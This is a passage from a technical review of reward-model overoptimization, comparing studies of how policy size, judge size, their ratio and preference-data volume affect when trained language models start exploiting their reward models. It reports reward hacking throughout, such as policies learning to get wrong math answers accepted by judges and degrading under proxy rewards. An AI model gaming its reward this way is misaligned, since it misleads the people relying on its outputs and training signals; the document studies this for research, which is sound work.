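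Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss. For each method and size they tried seven values of β, since a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries of 256 posts with the summaries in the dataset. They used the policy's win rate in place of gold reward.

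The win rate followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as the researchers allowed more KL. Within a single pass through the data, the runs with the loosest KL limits did best after about a quarter of the examples and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' PPO law fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the shape of their best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the data cannot distinguish between the two laws.

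At the same values of β, the smallest model (1B) degraded first, showing signs of overoptimization almost immediately. It also moved much further in KL than the larger models and won fewer comparisons. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if larger policies overoptimize sooner, but the experiment changes policy size and reward model size together. A 6.9B policy trained with DPO also has a 6.9B implicit reward model, which may have fewer errors than a 1B one. The result still counts against the parameter-ratio version of the gap view, since the models behaved differently at the same ratio.

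The small model may have done worse partly because it relied more on a crude rule based on summary length. Length alone predicted a much larger share of the variation in implicit reward for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. However, correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization, so length cannot have been the only problem.

Overoptimization under DPO also has a different mechanism. The policy goes wrong because the loss constrains only the answers in the comparison data. It cannot find a grader's errors by trial and error, because it does not generate answers for scoring during training. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the effect of the loss with a prompt that has three possible answers. The data contain one comparison in which the first answer beats the second, one in which the second beats the first, and none that include the third.

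The loss is lowest when the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each a probability of one half meets this condition, but so can a policy that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. A larger model might handle unjudged answers more sensibly, but that is a different skill from finding bad answers that a fixed reward model overrates. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a stronger policy finds them faster.

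### What the results imply for each measure

The evidence that policy size makes little difference is strongest when researchers measure training progress in KL. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at nearly the same KL. In Bai and colleagues' runs against a fixed 52B reward model, policies of very different sizes gained about the same reward at a given KL, at least early in training. Rafailov and colleagues' small model degraded earlier, but its implicit reward model was smaller too. A KL limit tuned on one policy is therefore a reasonable first guess for a policy a few times larger, but for one a hundred times larger, the only relevant evidence comes from early training.

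The results give no sign that larger policies do worse per unit of proxy reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for both policies. In the medical experiment, the larger policies earned more reward from the panel at a similar level of reward from GPT-4o-mini. Hou and colleagues' result would be evidence that larger policies do worse only if the 200B policy's proxy reward rose about as much as the 9B policy's. If it rose less, the 200B policy's smaller gain in quality might reflect its smaller gain in reward.

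The depth of overoptimization also seems to depend little on policy size. The three medical policies reached about the same exploitation rate, and in Wang's experiments with two much smaller policies, how deeply a policy fooled the judge depended mainly on the judge. But the measured depth depends on when a run stops. A policy that moves more slowly will look better at any fixed stopping point, even if it would eventually decline just as far.

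The results are least consistent when timing is measured in training steps. The largest medical policy peaked last, but under Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked first. When the judge in that study did not reason before its verdict, larger policies simply reached higher quality. Wang's comparison of two policies changed with the judge and with the level of exploitation he counted as onset. A developer therefore cannot take the safe number of steps from a smaller policy's run, or assume that the safe number is lower for a larger policy.

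## Whether absolute reward model size or the size ratio matters

A developer who trains a larger policy can keep the same reward model if only the reward model's absolute size affects overoptimization, but needs a larger one to keep overoptimization from getting worse if the ratio between the two sizes matters. Most experiments train policies of only one size, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

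### Why one policy size is not enough

Let R be the number of parameters in the reward model and P the number in the policy. Let Y measure how long the policy can train before trouble starts, for example the logarithm of the step at which gold reward peaks. A simple model of the outcome is

Y = a·log R + b·log P + constant.

If only the reward model's absolute size matters, policy size has no effect, so b = 0. If only the size ratio matters, Y depends only on log(R/P) = log R − log P, so b = −a.

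When every run uses the same policy size, b·log P is the same in every run and becomes part of the constant term, so the data can determine a but not b. Suppose a 1B policy peaks at step 100 with a 1B reward model and at step 200 with a 10B one. The larger reward model is ten times as large both in absolute terms and relative to the policy, so both accounts fit perfectly. Their predictions differ once the policy size changes. For a 10B policy trained against the 10B reward model, the absolute account predicts a peak at step 200 and the ratio account predicts one at step 100.

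Enlarging both models together doesn't answer the question either, because an experiment with a fixed ratio measures only the sum a + b. A sum above zero is evidence against the ratio account, but it doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the larger reward model or the larger policy.

To estimate both coefficients, researchers have to vary reward model size under one policy and policy size under one reward model. This is enough only if the two effects are additive. If policy size starts to matter once the policy is larger than the reward model, researchers also need to test the other combinations of sizes. Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments included a small design of this kind and gave an estimate of b close to zero, but with only two policy sizes.

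The choice of Y also matters. If Y is the quality of the final answers, b will usually be positive, because it includes everything a larger policy can do without help from the reward model. Neither account makes a prediction about this.

### Generators and verifiers in 2021

An early experiment shows the problem with using quality as the outcome. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, to write solutions and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They trained another model, the verifier, to predict which solutions reached the right answer. At test time, the verifier picked one of 100 solutions written by the generator, which is best-of-100 sampling with a reward model trained on correctness labels instead of preferences.

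When they varied the two sizes separately, a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. If L is the larger size and S the smaller, the difference between these two arrangements is

(a·log S + b·log L) − (a·log L + b·log S) = (b − a)·(log L − log S).

A positive difference means that b is greater than a. This seems to contradict both the absolute and the ratio account, since both imply that b should be smaller if larger verifiers help at all. But the experiment measures the share of problems solved, and a large generator solves more problems whichever of its solutions the verifier picks. The experiment therefore shows where extra parameters increased accuracy the most, not which arrangement best resists overoptimization.

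Verification worked well even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse rules to tell solutions apart. Such rules could be enough under light optimization but fail under heavier optimization. Indeed, with a 6B verifier, the share of problems solved rose until the generator wrote about 400 solutions per problem (roughly 5 nats by the best-of-n formula), then began to fall, which they attribute to solutions that fool the verifier. They report this curve for only one verifier size, so it cannot show whether the turning point depends on the verifier's absolute size or its size relative to the generator.

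A later comparison suggests that a large generator isn't always better. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o solve 181 mathematics problems itself and also check solutions from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Accuracy was the same, but GPT-4o used 483 tokens per problem as a solver and 193 as a checker, not counting the tokens Qwen3-4B generated.

### Two policies and eight judges

Wang designed an experiment to separate the judge's ability from its lead over the policy, and reported it in a single-author preprint in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction. Wang fixed a written plan for each stage before its runs and lists the departures from it.

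The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters. After brief training on worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems. The eight judges were instruction-tuned models with no special training as graders, ranging from 0.39 to 16 times the policy's size. Each judge received a problem and a solution, without the correct answer, and had to output whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No". Training used GRPO without a KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps. Wang ran 12 of the 16 possible pairings of judge and policy, two to four times each.

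To define exploitation, he set a cutoff for each pairing before reinforcement learning began, so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct solutions. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that score above this cutoff. Because every judge accepts some wrong solutions from the start, Wang measured the fooled fraction

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. For example, the 7B Qwen judge at first accepted 22% of the 1.5B policy's wrong solutions and later accepted 54%. The fooled fraction is therefore 0.32/0.78, or about 0.41.

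Onset is the first step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. Wang also reports onset at 0.3, because h under the 7B Qwen judge levelled off just below 0.5. Depth is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

Wang measured the judge's skill by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. He measured AUC on each policy's own solutions before reinforcement learning, so the same judge can have a different AUC for each policy.

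| Judge | Policy | Size ratio | AUC | Onset at 0.3 (step) | Onset at 0.5 (step) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 1.0 | 0.677 | 17 | 21 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 2.0 | 0.808 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 15.5 | 0.885 | 49 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 4.9 | 0.873 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
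| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 6.6 | 0.762 | 19 | 39 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 2.1 | 0.697 | 34 | 46 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 16.4 | 0.842 | 23 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 3.0 | 0.759 | 13 | 19 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 14.9 | 0.829 | 17 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.702 | 18 | 30 | 0.98 |

The onsets are averages from a statistical model that accounts for runs that ended before reaching the threshold. The figure of 192 is especially uncertain because only one of the four runs in that pairing reached 0.5.

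### When the judge with the larger lead failed sooner

Before any run with the 3B Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons in which the gap account and the judge account predict different results. One compares the 0.5B policy under the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy under the 7B judge. The 3B judge has the larger lead over its policy, at 6.3 times the size compared with 4.9. It also has the larger lead in skill, which Wang later defined as

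logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) = log[p/(1 − p)].

By this measure, the lead is 2.40 for the 3B judge and 1.49 for the 7B judge. If the lead determined when overoptimization begins, it should begin no sooner under the 3B judge than under the 7B judge. Instead, it began 3.5 times sooner under the 3B judge at the 0.5 threshold and 2.6 times sooner at 0.3. The depth was 0.82 under the 3B judge and 0.41 under the 7B judge. Onset also came earlier in KL, at 5 to 7 nats under the 3B judge and 14 to 16 under the 7B judge, although only two of the 7B judge's four runs had the necessary measurements.

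The other comparison gave the same result on a smaller scale. The 0.5B policy under the 1.5B judge reached the 0.5 threshold 1.9 times sooner than the 1.5B policy under the 3B judge, even though the 1.5B judge was again larger relative to its policy (3 times its size, compared with twice for the 3B judge).

Wang does not estimate a and b, but the six pairings with Qwen2.5 judges allow a rough estimate. Each doubling of the judge's size multiplied the onset step by about 1.6 at the 0.3 threshold and 2.3 at the 0.5 threshold. Each doubling of the policy's size multiplied it by 1.07 and 0.94, respectively. If only the size ratio mattered, doubling the policy's size would have divided the onset step by about 1.6 and 2.3. The estimates are much closer to b = 0, which would mean that policy size has no effect.

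However, the average combines policy effects in opposite directions. Under the 7B judge, the larger policy reached the 0.5 threshold at step 90 and the smaller one at about step 192, as the gap account predicts. At the 0.3 threshold the steps were 45 and 49, so the difference nearly disappeared. Under the 3B judge, the larger policy took longer at both thresholds. The 7B result counts as a policy effect under Wang's written decision rule, but he rejects that conclusion because it depends on the threshold. The policies also differ in size by only a factor of three, so a small b would be hard to detect.

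### Training on correct answers as a control

The usual overoptimization curve starts with real improvement, but in Wang's experiment no pairing raised average accuracy on the held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any evaluation. Accuracy fell sharply under weak judges. With the 1.5B Qwen judge, for example, the 0.5B policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%. The experiment therefore measures how quickly and how far a policy exploits errors the judge makes from the beginning, not when a useful reward stops being useful.

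Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang checked four of these pairings at step 50 and found that the policy's random samples had mostly moved closer to the answers it already gave when it always chose the most probable next token. Its accuracy under that kind of decoding had barely changed, so the rise in these four pairings may reflect little learning.

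To test whether the judges' rewards had kept the policies from improving, he repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. After 150 steps, the 1.5B policy had gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it could learn from this recipe and the judges' rewards had prevented it. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the recipe may explain its lack of progress under the judges.

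This complicates the two comparisons, because the 0.5B policy was on the side with the larger lead in both. A policy that gains little from learning the task might start exploiting the judge's errors sooner. But under the 7B judge, the 0.5B and 1.5B policies took about equally long to reach the 0.3 threshold, so most of the difference in the main comparison seems to come from replacing the 3B judge with the 7B judge.

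The exploits were simple mistakes. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Among 220 accepted answers that the automatic checker had marked wrong, 127 used the wrong method and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. Arithmetic slips were about as common under the 7B Qwen judge as under the smaller Qwen judges. The 7B judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but there was little sign that the errors it missed were subtler.

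### Why twelve pairings cannot separate judge skill from the gap

Across all 12 pairings, the policy fooled judges less deeply when they had a higher AUC. The Spearman rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the skill gap and depth was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. Neither AUC nor the skill gap clearly predicted onset, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.15.

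AUC looks like the better predictor, but Wang could not establish that it is. The difference between the two correlations was −0.38 for depth (interval −0.95 to 0.00) and 0.36 for onset at 0.3 (interval 0.00 to 0.91). These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 12 pairings as independent, even though many share a judge or a policy.

The two explanations are hard to separate because, for a given policy, the gap is the logit of AUC minus a constant, so ranking that policy's judges by gap or by AUC gives the same order. The policy is the 0.5B model in seven of the 12 pairings, so comparisons among those seven cannot distinguish the explanations. Adding more policies, rather than more judges, would solve this problem.

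AUC also depends on the policy. All four judges that Wang tested with both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's solutions, which supports one premise of the gap argument, that a stronger policy's mistakes are harder to detect. Yet under three of these four judges, the larger policy took longer to reach the 0.3 threshold. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) find in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the judge error a policy exploits first depends on both how often the policy triggers it and how often the judge accepts it, which is a reason to consider both the policy and the judge.

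### A smaller judge, and judges from other families

Only one pairing in Wang's study had a judge smaller than the policy. He had intended to use a 0.5B Qwen2.5 judge with the 1.5B policy, but its AUC of 0.581 fell below his minimum of 0.60. He used Qwen3-0.6B instead, which has 0.39 times as many parameters as the policy.

Onset came no earlier with this smaller judge than with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, which is the same size as the policy. It came at step 18 instead of 17 at the lower threshold, and at step 30 instead of 21 at the higher one. A strict ratio account predicts an earlier onset for the smaller judge, so this result is mild evidence against it. The depths were 0.98 and 0.97, both so close to the maximum of 1 that this measure could barely have shown a worse result for the smaller judge.

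However, Qwen3-0.6B was not clearly the weaker model. It solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, compared with 61% for the policy. Its AUC was slightly higher than the 1.5B judge's, and it came from a newer model family. Wang had stated before the runs that this pairing could not show which account was right.

The differences between families are harder to explain with any rule based on size. Three judges with 7B or 8B parameters graded the same 0.5B policy, so their size ratios were nearly equal, between 15 and 16, but the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. The 0.5B policy fooled the 7B OLMo judge about as deeply as it fooled the 3B Qwen judge. Within each family the larger judge did better, although the Llama and OLMo judges of different sizes came from different releases, which may have contributed.

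AUC put these three large judges in the right order, but there are exceptions. Qwen3-0.6B and the 3B Llama judge had almost the same AUC with the 1.5B policy, yet the policy fooled Qwen3-0.6B at step 18 and the Llama judge at step 34. Wang tested whether measurements made before training could predict depth for three held-out judges. AUC ordered all three correctly, but a random ordering would be correct one time in six.

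### Judges and policies in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, covered a wider range of policy sizes. They studied creative writing, which has no answer key. Their gold judge was a 32B Qwen3 model that they fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold judge to relabel about 21,800 other pairs, and trained judges with 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters on those labels.

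Each judge had two versions. The answer-only version learned from labelled examples to name the better story immediately. The reasoning version wrote out its reasoning first and learned through GRPO, with a reward for correct verdicts. Because the training method changed along with the format, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

The policies had 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters and trained with online DPO. At each step, a policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compared them in both orders. The trainer discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. The gold judge compared snapshots of the policies every ten steps over about 460 steps, and the researchers turned these comparisons into Elo ratings.

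The 4B policy was trained against all five judge sizes, and the 4B judge graded all four policy sizes. This covers eight of the 20 possible combinations, each run once with each of the two versions of the judge, for 16 runs in total. The design can estimate a and b if the effects of policy size and judge size add, but it can't show whether the effect of policy size depends on judge size.

Increasing the size of the answer-only judge continued to help even when the judge was larger than the policy. Averaged over its five best snapshots, the 4B policy scored 1467 with the 4B judge, 1513 with the 8B judge and 1630 with the 14B judge. The improvement was less regular with reasoning judges, where the policy scored 1488 at 8B and 1437 at 14B. The answer-only result suggests that a judge as large as the policy is not enough to get the full benefit. It does not show whether absolute size or the size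 ratio matters, because a larger judge would help in either case.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but they produced a lower peak than the answer-only judges in every combination of policy and judge except one of the eight, the 0.6B policy with the 4B judge. On average, the peak was 126 points higher with the answer-only judges. The 95% interval for this difference lay above zero in five combinations, but the intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons between stories, not variation between training runs.

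With the judge fixed at 4B, the answer-only version trailed the reasoning version by 35 points with the 0.6B policy but led it by 113, 135 and 302 points with the larger ones. When the judge's size varied instead, the lead showed no clear trend. Larger policies may therefore have exposed weaknesses in the 4B reasoning judge that smaller policies did not, though a single run per combination is weak evidence for this.

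### When the policies peaked

The best evidence in either study that the size gap between policy and judge matters is the timing of the peaks under the 4B reasoning judge. The 8B policy peaked near step 130 and the 4B policy near step 320, while the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked much later, near the end of the run. If only the judge's absolute size mattered, we would not expect this pattern, because the judge was the same for all four policies.

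The 4B policy shows clear overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while the gold judge's rating fell from 803 to 501. These ratings use different scales from each other and from the scores above. Across all eight combinations, policies lost an average of 130 points after their peak under reasoning judges and 60 under answer-only judges.

Judge size seemed to affect the timing too. The 4B policy peaked at step 460 with an 8B reasoning judge, where the recorded ratings end, and at step 440 with a 14B judge. These results fit a positive a and a negative b, but the ratings end too early to show whether a and b cancel. Raychev and colleagues did not train an 8B policy with an 8B reasoning judge, which would test this. If only the size ratio matters, that policy should peak near step 320, as the 4B policy did with the 4B judge.

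The policies may also have moved at different speeds, and the surviving KL records are too unreliable to compare the peaks by distance. Some values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

Answer-only judges produced no such early peak. Under the 4B answer-only judge, the 4B policy peaked at step 420 and the 8B policy at step 450. A longer run might have shown a decline, but in this run the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner.

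### Why the Elo fit measures quality

The Elo gains per doubling of judge size mentioned earlier come from almost the same formula as the one above. Raychev and colleagues used the policy's average gold rating over its five best snapshots as the outcome.

| Type of judge | Elo points per doubling of the policy | Elo points per doubling of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning | 119 | 116 |

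At face value, these numbers fit neither account. For answer-only judges, the policy coefficient should be 0 if absolute reward model size is what matters, and −136 if the size ratio is. But the outcome is quality, so the coefficient includes the advantage larger policies have in writing before training starts. Subtracting each policy's starting rating would remove some of this advantage.

Taking the five best snapshots also removes most of the information about overoptimization. The fit treats the 8B policy under the reasoning judge as a success because of its high peak, although its early decline is the study's clearest sign of overoptimization. To model overoptimization, a fit would need to predict where the peak occurs or how far performance falls after it.

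The fit is approximate even as a description of quality. It predicts that an 8B policy with a 4B answer-only judge would score 40 points higher than a 4B policy with an 8B judge, but the actual difference was 132. For reasoning judges, it predicts a 3-point advantage for the 8B policy with the 4B judge, but the 4B policy with the 8B judge scored 86 points higher. In these results, a developer dividing 12B parameters between the two models would do better with the larger policy if the judge is answer-only, but with the larger judge if it reasons.

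### A second opinion on the stories

The ratings all come from one gold judge, which belongs to the same model family as the training judges and also answers without reasoning. These similarities could partly explain why it gives higher ratings to policies trained by answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues therefore used a 235B Qwen3 model to compare stories from the best snapshots of four runs with the 4B policy, two using 4B judges and two using 14B judges.

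The policies trained by answer-only judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. They won 17 of 40 with the 4B judges and 25 of 40 with the 14B judges. The check is too small to show which type of judge trains policies that write better, and the 235B model used different instructions from the gold judge.

Some of the apparent advantage of answer-only judges may be specific to the gold judge. The gold ratings imply that policies trained by answer-only judges should have won about 69% of the comparisons with 4B judges and 82% with 14B judges. When the 235B model judged the comparisons, they won 42.5% and 62.5%. Both expected rates are above the 95% intervals for the observed rates.

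The stories give another reason for caution, because high gold ratings could coexist with a loss of variety that matters in creative writing. With the 4B policy and 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would probably object, but a judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect repetition across prompts.

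### Where the studies agree and differ

Both studies support making the judge larger, even when it is already larger than the policy. In Wang's experiments, moving from a 3B to a 7B Qwen judge delayed exploitation and made it shallower for both policies. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the 14B answer-only judge trained a better 4B policy than the 8B judge did. Neither study found a size at which the judge was large enough.

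The two studies' findings on policy size differ, but perhaps less than the headline results suggest. Wang's judges answered without reasoning, so the closest comparison is with the answer-only judges in the creative writing study. Under those judges, too, the larger policy did not peak sooner. The 8B policy peaked early only under a reasoning judge, and Wang did not test reasoning judges. The size ratio might matter only for reasoning judges, but the experiments also differed in task, training method and whether the judges had been trained for their role.

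The studies also measured different failures. Wang could check every answer against the correct number and counted the wrong answers that the judge accepted. Raychev and colleagues measured a fall in a learned judge's rating, which can reflect a change in style as well as a loss of quality. Wang notes that the ICLR 2026 conference rejected an earlier submission of the paper by Raychev and colleagues. His own preprint used only small models and a single task.

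Neither study tests a judge that is clearly weaker than a strong policy. In Wang's only pairing with a smaller judge, the two models solved about the same share of problems. Raychev and colleagues used a 0.6B judge with a 4B policy, a much lower size ratio, but a 4B model is far from strong by 2026 standards. Their judges had also trained on thousands of the gold judge's verdicts, so a judge with fewer parameters could still predict those preferences better than the policy could. Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable policy against a weaker judge, but they used only one policy, so their experiment cannot provide an estimate of b.

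## How far more preference data can replace a larger reward model

If a policy exploits its reward model too early, a developer can enlarge the reward model or train it on more comparisons. Both helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but only the effect of size followed a regular trend. Aouad and colleagues have since derived a law for the effect of data, which implies steeply diminishing returns. The benefit of more comparisons also depends on what they test and which policy wrote the answers.

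### A limit on what comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues treat reward optimization as a selection problem. They assume a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. A policy that uses no information about the rewards gets an average gold reward of μ. The developer has labels for M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and uses these labels to pick better responses within a KL budget K.

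The average gain in gold reward then satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL part of the bound follows from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the old policy, the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2), because the rewards are normal. This gives

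t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about responses outside the comparisons, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt, and the policy cannot do better than pick the best of them. The same calculation, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, shows that the best of 2pM normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

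In this argument, the policy gets the exact reward of every compared response, which real labels never provide. The bound therefore also holds for noisy labels and for reward models of any size. A larger reward model can bring the policy closer to the bound but not past it.

A policy can get fairly close to the upper bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses all M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. Picking the best relevant response then gives a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) if the KL budget allows it. Since log √M is half of log M, this falls short of the upper bound by a factor of about √2 when M is large. With noisy labels, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough of them.

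### How much optimization the data supports

The two limits are equal when the KL budget K is log(1 + 2pM). With a smaller budget, some of the information in the comparisons goes unused. With a larger one, the policy moves further from its starting point and risks overoptimization, with no prospect of more gold reward. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow like log(pM), so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more optimization.

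For best-of-n, KL is roughly log n − 1, so under this rule n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, M. The compare-every-pair construction allows only about half as much growth in KL, which would make n proportional to √M. PPO uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n, so the rule is not a literal KL limit for a PPO run.

More preference data raises the bound slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, about 40%. Raising it by another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons. The improvement is larger if few responses are relevant to each prompt. With p = 0.01, the same 500-fold increase in data raises the bound by 84%. The researchers describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts. A larger reward model might raise p by applying what it learned from one prompt to another. But the bound depends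 only on the product of p and M, so a tenfold rise in p has the same effect as ten times the data.

### The test with a 70B gold model

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. A 4B Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts.

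Each proxy was evaluated on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. Its score was the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached across values of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats of KL divergence). A straight line was then fitted to the scores of ten proxies, with √log M, log M, √M or M on the horizontal axis.

| Function of M | R² for the 0.6B proxy, clean labels |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
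| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The fit to √log M was also good for the 1.7B proxy (0.989) and the 4B proxy (0.972). The fit changed little when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 responses to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty.

The fit was looser with noisy labels (about a third differed from the gold model's ranking). R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.963 for the two smaller proxies, and log M fitted the 0.6B proxy slightly better than √log M, though the difference was not statistically significant. With clean labels, √log M predicted significantly better than log M for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

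These two functions have almost the same shape over this range, so they are hard to tell apart. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. The experiment is much better evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M than for the exact square root of the logarithm. The fitted lines also have a free intercept, so the measured gain need not rise by the 40% in the example above.

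The number of prompts and the number of training steps also grew with M. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the results combine the effects of more comparisons and more varied ones. Each update used 600 comparisons and training made one pass through the data, so proxies trained on the smallest dataset received one update and those trained on the largest received 500. Gao and colleagues had found that extra passes through a small dataset did not help, which suggests that the number of steps alone explains little, but Aouad and colleagues did not repeat that check.

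### Why the law does not predict the decline

The bound is an upper limit on gold reward. It stays flat once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), whereas gold reward in real experiments often falls as K increases further.

In their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy reward model that scores each response at its expected gold reward given the labels. A response that appears in no comparison gets the average score, μ. For any policy that chooses responses using only the labels and the prompt, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward, so one cannot rise while the other falls. A trained reward model behaves differently because it extrapolates to unfamiliar responses, which their theory leaves out.

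The experiments did not involve training a policy either. Best-of-n and tilting both choose among the starting policy's responses, so they are milder tests than a long PPO run. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with policy training and human preferences to future work. The theory's assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems less of a problem. In four prompts they examined, the gold rewards were skewed toward low values, but the law still fitted well.

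They fitted their law separately for each proxy reward model size, so it doesn't show how many more comparisons would make up for having fewer parameters. We need studies that vary both to estimate that.

### Fifteen million votes from a forum

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) varied both the amount of preference data and the size of the reward model on a much larger scale. The researchers collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 72B parameters on these pairs and tracked the loss on three kinds of tests.

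On adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics, coding and science questions, more data did not improve the 1.5B model on any test. The 7B model improved slightly on two but got worse on harder ones, including GPQA. Only the 72B model improved across all the areas tested.

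On tests of subjective preference, more data did not lower the loss at any model size. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this to style, because the models relied less on length and formatting as training continued, while many of the human and GPT-4 labels in these tests favored long, heavily formatted answers. After they corrected for style, the 72B model generally did better than the 7B model, but more data still did not improve the results.

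The analysis of length matters for overoptimization because a preference for long answers is easy to exploit. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter. Accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. A reward model can learn from a small dataset that longer answers are usually better, and it uses most of the later data to learn the exceptions.

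The team also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers from a 7B policy. On the Arena Hard benchmark, where a language model judges the answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million comparisons, and the 72B reward model did much better than the 7B one. On AlpacaEval, whose scores favor longer answers unless corrected for length, the 72B model did best after only 0.6 million. Best-of-256 applies only about 4.5 nats of optimization, so these results are weak evidence of how the reward models would hold up in a long training run.

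### Pre-training a reward model without human labels

Pre-training the reward model on a related task is another way to deal with the shortage of human comparisons. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called POLAR. The reward model takes a prompt and two answers and learns to give a higher score when both answers come from the same language model than when they come from different ones. This stage needs no human labels. The researchers then fine-tune the reward model on a smaller set of human rankings. The finished model scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

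They trained five models with 50M to 1B parameters on up to 54 billion tokens and found that the validation loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425).

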